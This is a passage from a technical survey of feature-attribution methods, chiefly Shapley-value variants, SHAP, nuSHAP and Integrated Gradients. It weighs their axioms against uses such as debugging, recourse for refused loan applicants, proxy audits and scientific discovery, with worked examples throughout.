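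The set of good models, often called the Rashomon set, can change greatly when the data are resampled. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled an artificial data set of 124 observations 500 times, and the number of good models ranged from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them didn't depend on it. In another resample, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model depended on it. Donnelly and colleagues therefore also average over resamples, and report a distribution of importance for each variable.

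### One model or a training procedure

Donnelly and colleagues want to learn about the process that generated the data rather than about any one model. They assume that models which match the true process in accuracy also match it in variable importance. This assumption fails when two columns are identical, because a model that uses the wrong column is exactly as accurate as one that uses the right one. Averaging can show how evidence is spread over the good models, but a scientist can't use it to determine which of two identical measurements matters.

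Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness concerns one model, while stability concerns all the models the training procedure might produce. Much of the conflict comes from using one ranking to describe both. Someone debugging the deployed model needs attributions for that model, and these aren't flawed just because another model would have different ones. But if the goal is to choose which measurements to collect for future models, it matters which features remain important after retraining.

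The distinction matters for their claim that audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable". In their scenario, two auditors train the same kind of model with different seeds and reach opposite conclusions. Both may be right, because they examined different models. An auditor with access to the deployed model can examine it instead of training another.

The choice is harder for refused applicants. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender consulted for 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants. Averaging across the models made the reasons consistent, but a notice based on the average would describe 25 models when the lender used only one to decide. A notice based on the deployed model alone would be accurate, but might lead the applicant to work on a feature that matters less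 after the next retraining.

A lender could avoid this mismatch by basing its decision on the models' average prediction. As Laberge and colleagues note, for attribution methods that satisfy linearity, averaging the models' attributions gives exactly the attribution of their average prediction. This requires keeping the attributions' signs. If a feature's attribution is 1 in one model and −1 in another, it is 0 in the average model, but averaging the magnitudes, as DASH does, gives 1.

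## Averaging over feature sets, and features that logically matter

Averaging the attributions of several models explains their average prediction only if the attribution method is linear. Within a single model, linearity in the value function v makes each attribution a weighted sum of the values v(S) of feature sets S, with the same weights for every v. With three features, Shapley's formula gives a weight of 1/3 to what a feature adds when it comes first, 1/6 to what it adds after each of the others alone, and 1/3 to what it adds after both. A user who accepts linearity can't look at the model and then decide that only some of these comparisons matter.

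### Is additivity a natural demand?

Kumar and colleagues see little meaning in the sum of two games, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. They also point out that people explain things selectively. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation, which isn't. Kumar and colleagues consider this at odds with dividing the credit among the temperature and both mutations.

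The conflict is milder than they suggest. For a beetle with both mutations, let v be 1 when the known facts guarantee long wings and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so it does rank the necessary cause first. But it can't leave the mutations out, so someone who wants a selective explanation has to shorten the list afterwards.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that, without linearity, the other axioms on v also permit a much cruder rule, which gives zero to every feature that never changes v and splits the total equally among the rest. In the lender's additive score, where the applicant is 70 points ahead of the baseline, income and time in the job would get 35 each instead of 40 and 30. Kumar and colleagues reply that Shapley values are just as uninformative for their example, a product of features that average zero. However, the equal split is easier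 to defend there.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985, without assuming linearity, that completeness, symmetry in v and a monotonicity axiom single out Shapley's formula. The monotonicity axiom is essentially Lundberg and Lee's consistency, and the equal split violates it. Suppose the lender doubles the points for each year in the job. Income still adds 40 points to any set, but the total rises to 100, so income's equal share rises from 35 to 50. If the lender then reverses the change, income's share falls back to 35 even though its contribution hasn't changed. Anyone who rejects linearity must therefore also reject at least one of Young's three axioms, which are harder to dismiss as a mathematical convenience.

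### Trees and models with several outputs

The practical argument for linearity is that it makes tree ensembles easier to explain. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees and a boosted model adds them up, so software such as TreeSHAP can explain one tree at a time and combine the results. Conditional Shapley values also allow this, provided that every tree has the same players. This is mainly an argument about computation, since a refused applicant has no interest in single trees. It also applies only to the quantity that the trees add up, which for a boosted classifier is usually log-odds. The attributions for the classifier's probability or final decision need not be the sum of the attributions for its trees.

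Linearity also restricts how a method can explain a model with several outputs, such as a classifier that gives a probability for each of ten digits. Researchers proved in 2026 that the Shapley axioms force a method to explain each output separately. The unanimity games behind Shapley's theorem suggest why. In these games, a group of features produces a list of numbers, one per output, only when the whole group is present. Symmetry divides each number equally among the group's features, and linearity then adds up these results output by output. A feature's attribution for the digit 3 therefore can't depend on how it affects the probability of 8. Users can still subtract one attribution from the other to ask why the model chose 3 over 8, but the axioms don't cover a single score for how much a feature changes the whole list of probabilities.

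### Choosing features for a model

The fixed weights can lead to poor choices when developers use Shapley values to decide which features to keep. Here, v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the features in S, and the developer keeps the features with the largest shares. In *Shapley Values for Feature Selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use toy examples to argue that the axioms can work against selecting good features.

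A case with three features illustrates the problem. Let B and C be fair coins, and let the target be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Feature A is a noisy copy of the target that is right 90% of the time. Guessing is right half the time, and a model with a single coin does no better. A model with A but not both coins is right 90% of the time, and a model with both coins is always right. Shapley's formula divides the 50-point improvement over guessing into 26.7 points for A and 11.7 for each coin.

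A developer who can use only two features and keeps the two ranked highest will pick A and one coin, for an accuracy of 90%, although the two coins alone would give 100%. A ranks high because of comparisons in which at least one coin is missing. Those comparisons don't matter to a developer who can use both coins, but the developer can't ignore them without violating the axioms. Comparing the three possible pairs directly would give the right answer.

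### Which features guarantee the prediction?

A different approach is to identify which of the input's values guarantee the prediction. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their values in the input guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. A feature the model never uses is always irrelevant, but a feature it does use can be relevant for one applicant and irrelevant for another.

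One of their functions makes a plausible lending rule. The lender judges employed applicants by income and self-employed applicants by savings. Let x₁ = 1 mean that the applicant is employed, x₂ = 1 that income is high and x₃ = 1 that savings are large. The output is 1, for approval, when

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃).

Huang and Marques-Silva use the expected-value v, which averages the output over the unknown features, with all eight inputs equally likely. This makes the features independent, so the dispute over correlated data does not apply to the example.

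Two employed loan applicants have large savings. The lender refuses the one with a low income and approves the one with a high income.

| Known features | v for (1, 0, 1), refused | v for (1, 1, 1), approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Employment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Savings | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Employment, income | 0 | 1 |
| Employment, savings | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income, savings | 1/2 | 1 |
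| All three | 0 | 1 |

For the refused applicant, the only minimal sufficient set is employment and income, because an employed person with a low income never gets the loan. Savings are irrelevant. But their Shapley value is

(1/3)·(3/4 − 1/2) + (1/6)·(1/2 − 1/2) + (1/6)·(1/2 − 1/4) + (1/3)·(0 − 0) = 1/8.

Employment gets −1/4 and income −3/8, and the three numbers add up to −1/2, as completeness requires.

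The approved applicant has two minimal sufficient sets, employment with income and income with savings, so all three features are relevant. Yet the Shapley value of employment is

(1/3)·(1/2 − 1/2) + (1/6)·(1 − 3/4) + (1/6)·(1/2 − 3/4) + (1/3)·(1 − 1) = 0.

Knowing that the applicant is employed raises the average output if we already know the income, and lowers it by the same amount if we already know the savings. The two effects have equal weight, so they cancel.

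This cancellation also occurs in larger functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) takes any non-constant Boolean function, makes two copies of it on separate sets of features, and adds a switch feature that selects which copy the model uses. If both copies have the same input values, and those values give the output 1, the switch is relevant but its Shapley value is zero, because exchanging the copies turns every positive contribution of the switch into an equal negative one.

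An irrelevant feature can even have the largest share. One example is a model that outputs 1 when x₄ is 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1, 1), x₄ is irrelevant because the first three values are all 1, which makes the output 0 whatever x₄ is. But x₄ gets about 0.17, while each of the other features gets about −0.12.

### How damaging are the counterexamples?

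The calculations are correct, but "misleading" is too strong a word for some of the results. The refused applicant's savings have a positive share because large savings count in favour of approval. The approved applicant's employment has a share of zero, which is also reasonable, since that person would get the loan even if self-employed.

Irrelevant features can still matter, although *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk (Marques-Silva, 2026), describes them as "absolutely unimportant". The refused applicant would get the loan by becoming self-employed, but only because their savings are large. The savings don't need to change, so they belong to no minimal set of changes and count as irrelevant. Relevance doesn't take into account the conditions that make a change effective.

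A regression example in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) is harder to dismiss. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), x₁ guarantees the output whatever the value of x₂, but x₁ gets a share of 0 and x₂ gets 1/4. Marques-Silva and colleagues generalise the example by replacing 3/2 with 1 + 2α and −1/2 with 1 − 6α, for any nonzero α. The shares are then 0 and α, so x₂ can have any nonzero share without any change to the outputs where x₁ = 1. Someone who reads the shares as reasons for this particular output will look at the wrong feature.

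It is unclear how often this happens in trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva searched Boolean functions of three and four features and describe the failures as not at all uncommon. Their proofs for larger numbers of features show that failures exist at every size, but not that they are frequent. For five features, they prove that a relevant feature gets zero in at least 14 of about 4.3 billion functions. They call their bounds loose, so the real number may be far higher.

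Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, extend the examples to continuous models with bounded slopes, and argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. That would make sense where researchers used SHAP to find the features that guarantee a prediction, but it doesn't follow where they used it only to explain how a prediction came to differ from the average.

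### The same formula with a new value function

In their first papers, Huang and Marques-Silva argued against Shapley values for explanation in general. By 2025, they and Létoffé blamed only the expected-value v. The later view is right as far as Shapley's theorem is concerned. The refused applicant's savings change v, so the null-player axiom never required their attribution to be zero.

To test the diagnosis, Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Political scientists have long used the formula this way to measure voting power, setting v to 1 for a coalition with enough votes to win.

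With this v, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding a feature can make an insufficient set sufficient but never the reverse, so every contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel. If a feature completes a sufficient set, some minimal sufficient set contains it. Conversely, a feature in a minimal sufficient set completes that set when it is added last.

| Applicant | Version | Employment | Income | Savings |
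|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, (1, 0, 1) | Expected value | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| Refused, (1, 0, 1) | Sufficiency | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Approved, (1, 1, 1) | Expected value | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Approved, (1, 1, 1) | Sufficiency | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The repaired scores also work for classes that have no numerical order, such as types of animal, and don't depend on how a developer numbers them.

Switching to a single baseline would not have been enough. Létoffé and colleagues give a model that outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), baseline Shapley values give 0 to x₁, even though x₁ = 1 guarantees the output, and 1 to x₂. They also say that baseline Shapley values are well defined only for yes-or-no features whose baseline values are all the opposite of the input's. Their argument shows only that in other cases the values don't depend on some of the model's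 outputs, which is a limitation but doesn't make them undefined.

A milder repair sets v(S) to the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S are known. This takes little extra work, because existing SHAP software can be run on a model that outputs 1 if the prediction is the same and 0 if it is different. On six small decision trees with more than two output values, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. But for yes-or-no outputs, this v can change only the signs of the shares, not their sizes, and the refused applicant's savings would still get −1/8.

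### Relevance conflicts with linearity in the model

The sufficiency version satisfies linearity in v, like every use of Shapley's formula, but not linearity in f. Changing v can't fix this, because no attribution method can be linear in f and also give zero to exactly the irrelevant features. A case with two yes-or-no features and the input (1, 1) is enough to prove that the two requirements conflict.

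1. Let f = (1 − x₁)·x₂ and g = (1 − x₁)·(1 − 2x₂). In both models, x₁ = 1 guarantees the output 0 and x₂ = 1 does not. So x₂ is irrelevant and gets zero in each.
2. The sum f + g equals (1 − x₁)·(1 − x₂). Here x₂ = 1 guarantees the output 0 by itself, so x₂ is relevant and must get a nonzero share.
3. By linearity in f, its share in the sum is 0 + 0, which is a contradiction.

The proof doesn't use Shapley's formula, so it applies to any attribution method. The reply that the problem lies only in v is therefore incomplete. A user who changes v can keep Shapley's axioms, but can no longer explain an ensemble by adding up the attributions of its trees.

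### What the repaired scores leave out

The sufficiency scores always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they don't show how far a feature moved the output or in which direction. For a numerical output, someone must also choose how large a change counts as a different prediction. Suppose that in the additive loan score any change of more than one point counts. Only income and time in the job together guarantee the applicant's score, so each gets 1/2, even though they contributed 40 and 30 points. Kumar and colleagues consider this equal split unhelpful for linear models. The repair therefore suits questions about a decision, such as approval or refusal, much better than questions about the size of a score.

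The sufficiency scores are also harder to compute exactly. For a class of logic circuits called d-DNNF, algorithms can compute expected-value Shapley values in polynomial time. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the sufficiency scores for the same circuits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Huang and Marques-Silva predicted this in 2023, because any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features also identifies the relevant ones, and identifying them is already hard for these circuits.

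The program nuSHAP avoids the difficulty with two approximations. It samples orderings, and it checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A set counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained one on those features has the same prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the result is accurate for the sample but not necessarily for the model. A relevant feature can also get an estimate of zero if none of the sampled orderings reveals its effect.

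Sparse data can undo the main benefit of the repair, just as exact matching distorts conditional Shapley values. If nobody else in the sample has the applicant's exact income or years in the job, each of the two features counts as sufficient on its own and gets 1/2, even if the model ignores income. The method allows near matches, which would help, but someone then has to choose how close a match must be.

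Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a data set with four features and close to zero on images of handwritten digits. nuSHAP was slower than SHAP on the smallest data sets but took 49 seconds per image instead of 281. The low overlap confirms that the choice of v matters in practice. It doesn't show that SHAP's rankings are wrong, because the two programs estimate different quantities, and only someone who already wants relevance has a reason to treat nuSHAP's ranking as the standard.

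## Choosing axioms for a purpose

SHAP and nuSHAP can both be right about the same image because they measure different things. Most choices between axioms likewise depend on what the user wants to know, so the user has to decide that before choosing.

Suppose a lender's model computes the score x₁·x₂, where x₁ is 1 for steady income, x₂ is 1 for a good repayment record, and each is 0 otherwise. The model ignores a third column, x₃, which always equals x₁, perhaps because a second agency supplies the same fact. The variables x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. An applicant at (1, 1, 1) scores 1, and the average score is 1/4.

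| Method | Income x₁ | Record x₂ | Copy x₃ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | How steeply does the output respond to each input on its own? |
| Baseline Shapley, b = (0, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | How should the gap to an applicant with neither advantage be divided? |
| Baseline Shapley, b = (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Why does this applicant outscore one with an equally good record but no steady income? |
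| Marginal Shapley | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | Which inputs to the program put the score above average? |
| Conditional Shapley | 1/6 | 5/12 | 1/6 | How much does learning each fact change the score one would expect? |

The marginal row averages over four equally common baselines. The shares of x₁ and x₂ are (1/2, 1/2) against applicants with neither advantage, (1, 0) against those with only the record, (0, 1) against those with only the income, and (0, 0) against those with both. In the conditional row, x₂ gets the most only because the income column appears twice. If x₁ and x₂ were the only players, or if x₁ and x₃ counted as one player, the income and the record would each get 3/8.

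An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second agency's feed breaks needs a method that assigns zero to x₃. Someone who sees only applicants and scores can't tell x₁·x₂ from x₃·x₂, and only the conditional row is the same for both models. The model x₁²·x₂ gives every applicant the same score as x₁·x₂, but its gradient is (2, 1, 0), because the gradient depends on values between 0 and 1, which never occur in yes-or-no columns.

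### The model or the data

Chen and colleagues (2020) advise using marginal values to explain a model and conditional values to learn about the data, and they support each recommendation with an experiment.

For the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features twice, by marginal and by conditional Shapley value. Following each ranking, they set the top feature to its average over applicants, then the next, for up to ten features, and recorded the change in the predicted log-odds of default after each step. The marginal ranking lowered the log-odds far more than the conditional one.

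The design guarantees this result. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so the marginal Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its average. This is also how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its average, so ranking by marginal values gives the largest possible fall at every step. The experiment still measures how much an applicant would lose by following the conditional ranking, but it only roughly approximates recourse because applicants cannot set their age to the average.

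Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes affected it. They trained a lasso and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 causal genes than marginal values at each position in the ranking, and both did better than a random order.

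The conditional ranking does better because it shares credit among correlated features. The paper illustrates this with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional values are 1, 2.45 and 2.55. A lasso often keeps the wrong gene from a correlated group, and sharing the credit brings the right one back into the list. It also adds genes that have no effect, which is acceptable when the list is a set of candidates for laboratory testing and missing a gene is worse than wasting a test.

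The last experiment weakens the case for using conditional values for discovery. Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which penalises squared as well as absolute coefficients and so spreads weight over correlated genes. Marginal values recovered more causal genes for the elastic net than for the lasso, and Chen and colleagues judged the result about as good as conditional values for the lasso. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. A scientist can therefore train a model that spreads credit over correlated features and still explain it with a method that satisfies the dummy axiom.

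### The comparison behind the question

Merrick and Taly would start by asking "why this prediction rather than that one?" and use the comparison prediction to choose the reference inputs. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly bases the choice of reference distribution on what the person asking wants to know, and favors the marginal distribution for explaining a model as a whole.

This approach exposes a weakness in the default, ordinary Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues point out that these values explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, even if no case has that output. In the lender's example, the average is 1/4, but every applicant scores either 0 or 1.

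An average over many references can also hide the pattern the user is looking for. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. The hour of day had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with a single reference, but its average attribution was only 3 rentals because its positive and negative values cancelled. The average was also unreliable with few references. With 100 references, it was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1.

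Their remedy is to group the references that yield similar attributions. In a model that predicts whether adults earn over $50,000, one well-educated person had a surprisingly low prediction. Education had an attribution of −0.01 relative to everyone, but −0.47 relative to one cluster of 2.1% of the references.

Baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can divide the same difference in model output differently, even when they use the same baseline. A user with continuous features therefore still has to choose between demand monotonicity and proportionality after choosing a baseline.

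### The neighbourhood to approximate

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple function g, usually linear, fitted to the model f near the input. They show that eight common methods fit this description, with different neighbourhoods and different measures of error. SmoothGrad matches the slopes of g to those of f under small random noise. Integrated Gradients does so along the line from zero to the input. LIME and Kernel SHAP match the outputs of g and f when some features are switched off.

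Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns what such a fit can achieve. Let G be the class of simple functions, and let ℓ be a loss that measures the error of g at an input. Define the distance from the model to the class as

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs x of ℓ(f, g, x) ].

If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, then its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

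The proof takes one step and does not use the bound ε. By definition, every function in G has a loss of at least d(f, G) at some input, so one can choose a neighbourhood containing that input. If the model itself belongs to G, the distance is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint, as Han and colleagues note.

For the score x₁·x₂, the gradient at (1, 1) corresponds to the linear function x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is right when at most one feature changes to 0 but gives −1 at (0, 0), where the score is 0. The zero-baseline shares correspond to (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is right at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but wrong by 1/2 when only one feature changes. Any linear function must be wrong by at least 1/4 at one or more of the four points where each feature is 0 or 1, because f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) equals 1 for the score and 0 for any linear function.

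The theorem therefore formalizes a modest point: a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere. It doesn't prove that two given methods must disagree, or that an explanation fails in the neighbourhood the user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues contrast it with their own result, which covers the region around the input being explained.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method whose explanation recovers the model when the model is itself a simple function. For a linear model with continuous features, gradients and SmoothGrad return the weights, while Kernel SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients return each weight times the feature's value. They therefore recommend gradient-based methods such as gradients and SmoothGrad for continuous data, and methods that switch features off for binary data.

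The recommendation for continuous data rests on the assumption that users want slopes. In the additive loan score, 2 points per thousand of income is a slope, and 40 points is a contribution relative to the baseline. Both are correct, but a refused applicant may well prefer the contribution. The recommendation for yes-or-no data is easier to accept, given the two gradients of the lender's score.

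In their last experiment, as in the LendingClub experiment, the design of the test largely determined which method did best. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of countries, then perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important. The better the method, the less this should change the prediction. Kernel SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients were among the best when they replaced features with zero, but gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead.

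### A defined task

Bilodeau and colleagues avoid that problem by using the task itself as the test. The user states what the answer would be used for, then either runs the model directly or checks whether an attribution predicts what running it would show.

One of their examples is a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio. The hazard ratio compares death rates between treated and untreated patients. But a value near zero can also result from effects that cancel out. Dropping the criterion and recomputing the hazard ratio would show whether the criterion has an effect for any given set of other criteria.

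Methods with weaker axiomatic support can also do better in tests. On some tabular data sets, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on the recourse and spurious-feature tasks where SHAP and Integrated Gradients did poorly. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, without strong knowledge of the data and the model, nobody can know in advance which method will work.

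This is the safest of the approaches, but the user has to start with a question. Someone who has just found an odd prediction in a dataset with 200 columns doesn't have one yet, and an attribution can at least help them decide where to look.

### Building attribution from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, regard completeness and the dummy axiom as too restrictive. If a model uses only one feature, the two axioms together require that feature to receive the whole difference between the model's output at the input x and its output at the baseline b. Under any method that also satisfies linearity, feature i of a smooth model f receives ∂ᵢf(x₀)(xᵢ − bᵢ), plus whatever the method attributes to that feature for the part of f that the linear approximation at x₀ leaves out.

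They conclude that all such methods resemble the gradient times the input. This holds only when the model is nearly linear, because their bound on the remainder grows with the model's curvature. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the gradient term is (1, 1) and the remainder is (−1/2, −1/2), half as large as the gradient term.

Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other two axioms. They start with a model that outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. A feature scores only if its value lies within the rectangle's range for that feature, and its score is the length of the rectangle's other side. They then build other models by adding up rectangles. For two features between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau obtain

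φ₁(x) = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy,

the average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other feature varies uniformly.

This starting point can give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use. For the model f = x₁, the unused second feature gets 1/2, the model's average output. Subtracting the average output from every score would fix that, but would give 1/4 to each feature of x₁·x₂. These shares add up to 1/2 rather than 3/4, because the method ignores what the features contribute jointly. Choosing a score for rectangles plays much the same role as choosing a value function, so it needs a justification too.

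The more useful part of the proposal is a continuity condition, which requires that a small change in the model's outputs change the attributions only slightly. Integrated Gradients violates it. If a developer adds 0.001·sin(5000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model, no output changes by more than 0.001, but the attributions at (1, 1) with a zero baseline change by 5 and −5, because the added term has slope 5 in x₁ and −5 in x₂ all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The baseline Shapley values change by at most 0.001. Someone who cares about the model's outputs and not its slopes therefore has a good reason to prefer baseline Shapley.

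### Five purposes

None of these positions fits every use, so the table gives a recommendation for each of five common purposes. In the table, "agreement" again means equal attributions for models that match on real data.

| Purpose | Keep | Give up | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Dummy; completeness relative to a chosen reference case | Agreement | Replace the suspect values and rerun the model |
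| Recourse | Advice that changes the decision when followed | Completeness relative to a distant baseline; robustness where it conflicts | Rescore the application with the proposed change |
| Auditing for proxies | Dummy for direct use; agreement for indirect use | A single set of shares for both | Change the protected attribute alone; then try to predict it from the features the model uses |
| Scientific discovery | Agreement; stability under retraining | Dummy; often completeness | Repeat with new samples and other model types, then experiment |
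| Reporting a ranking | Stability under retraining; consistency with every good model | Total ranking | Retrain with new seeds and resampled data |

To debug a model, an engineer needs to know which features it uses, so a feature it ignores must get zero attribution. When features are redundant, no method can satisfy this requirement together with both agreement and completeness, so the engineer should give up agreement. A good reference input is a similar case that the model handled correctly, because completeness then makes the attributions add up to the difference between that case's output and the one being debugged.

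Switching one column at a time is simpler but can miss a fault. Suppose a score is 1 when either of two flags is set, and both are set by mistake. Clearing only one flag leaves the score at 1. Baseline Shapley values, computed relative to a case with neither flag set, give each flag 1/2.

Kumar and colleagues object to the hybrid inputs this requires, while Janzing and colleagues defend them. The defence is stronger for debugging, because a broken data feed produces such inputs.

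For recourse, advice has to change the decision when the applicant follows it, so this requirement takes priority over robustness in the cases where Fokkema and colleagues proved that the two conflict. Completeness relative to an average applicant doesn't help, because it compares the applicant with people they can't become.

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for refused applicants, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such values can be no better than guessing. The findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues tested a model with linear log-odds, and Bilodeau and colleagues exclude linear models from their theorem because attributions identify them correctly. With a more flexible model, the lender should rescore the application.

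The harder disagreement is about which other facts should change when the lender rescores the application. Heskes and colleagues would update every fact that the applicant's change affects, which requires a causal model.

**Auditing for proxies.** An auditor needs to know whether a model uses the protected attribute and whether it relies on proxies for that attribute, and no single set of attributions can answer both questions. The first requires a method that satisfies the dummy axiom, which gives unused features no credit. Conditional values violate this axiom. In Merrick and Taly's hiring example, they gave equal credit to sex and lifting ability although the model used only sex. The second question requires a method that can credit an unused feature, as conditional values did for body mass index in Chen and colleagues' mortality model.

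Sundararajan and Najmi consider it misleading to credit a column the model doesn't use, while Chen and colleagues consider such credit useful for detecting bias. It is useful only to a reader who knows that the model may not use the column. Chen and colleagues concede that checking correlations is a simpler way to look for stand-ins.

Antonio Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes another check, in which an auditor trains a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the model's Shapley values alone. Suppose x₃ in the lender's example is the protected attribute. Its marginal share is always zero, but the share of x₁ is 3/8 or 1/8 when x₃ is 1, and −3/8 or −1/8 when x₃ is 0. The classifier could therefore predict x₃ perfectly.

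Success at this guessing shows dependence, but someone still has to decide whether that dependence is justified. The classifier would succeed equally well if x₁ were a legitimate qualification that one group has more often, so the thesis goes too far in treating success as proof that the model treats the groups differently. Another paper in the thesis proposes a test for the dependence that remains after accounting for legitimate features.

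**Scientific discovery.** A scientist doesn't care which of two equivalent columns a model used, so agreement matters more than the dummy axiom when only one model is available. Completeness can be dropped if the aim is to find candidates rather than to divide a total, and dropping it allows scores that don't change when someone adds a duplicate column.

This row is not a strict rule, since the elastic-net result shows that a model that spreads its weights can serve the same purpose under marginal values. Donnelly and colleagues would go further and average over many good models and resampled data sets. None of this separates causes from correlates, as those who favour causal versions of the Shapley value would point out, but their methods assume a causal structure that the scientist may be trying to discover. Merging duplicate columns before computing shares is easy and, judging by the 5/12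 for x₂, worthwhile.

**Reporting a ranking.** A ranking meant to hold beyond one trained model should still hold after retraining, so it should leave two features unordered when equally good models order them differently. For a report that people will act on, Laberge and colleagues' partial order is safer than Caraker and colleagues' averaged ranking because it never contradicts a good model, though it may leave few pairs of features ordered. If the ranking describes only the deployed model, a total ranking is fine, provided readers know that the next version of the model may reverse it.

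### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Few people choose a method this deliberately. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. By disagreement they mostly meant that the methods gave different top features, or ranked or signed them differently. All but one thought the attribution values were not comparable across methods.

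In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations for a model trained on COMPAS, a data set of defendants' reoffending risk scores. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons cited a method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, participants said one explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is a poor way to discover unexpected model behavior.

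The study's best-known figure is that 86% of respondents relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements between explanations. That is 12 of the 14 participants who reported meeting the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules and five had no answer, while the other two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The figure suggests a lack of guidance, but the sample is too small to establish how common it is.

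Much of the disagreement between methods comes from comparing different quantities. On the COMPAS data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient times the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This is expected if one pair measures slopes and the other measures contributions. Agreement also depends on the choice of features. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images divided into large regions, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on individual pixels was 0.001.

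*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds the same pattern in lending when it compares SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.43, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. The main reasons listed in a notice to an applicant could therefore depend heavily on which method the lender uses.

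*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, to a degree the developer controls. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is useful. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can agree exactly on the additive models in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof and still mislead the user.

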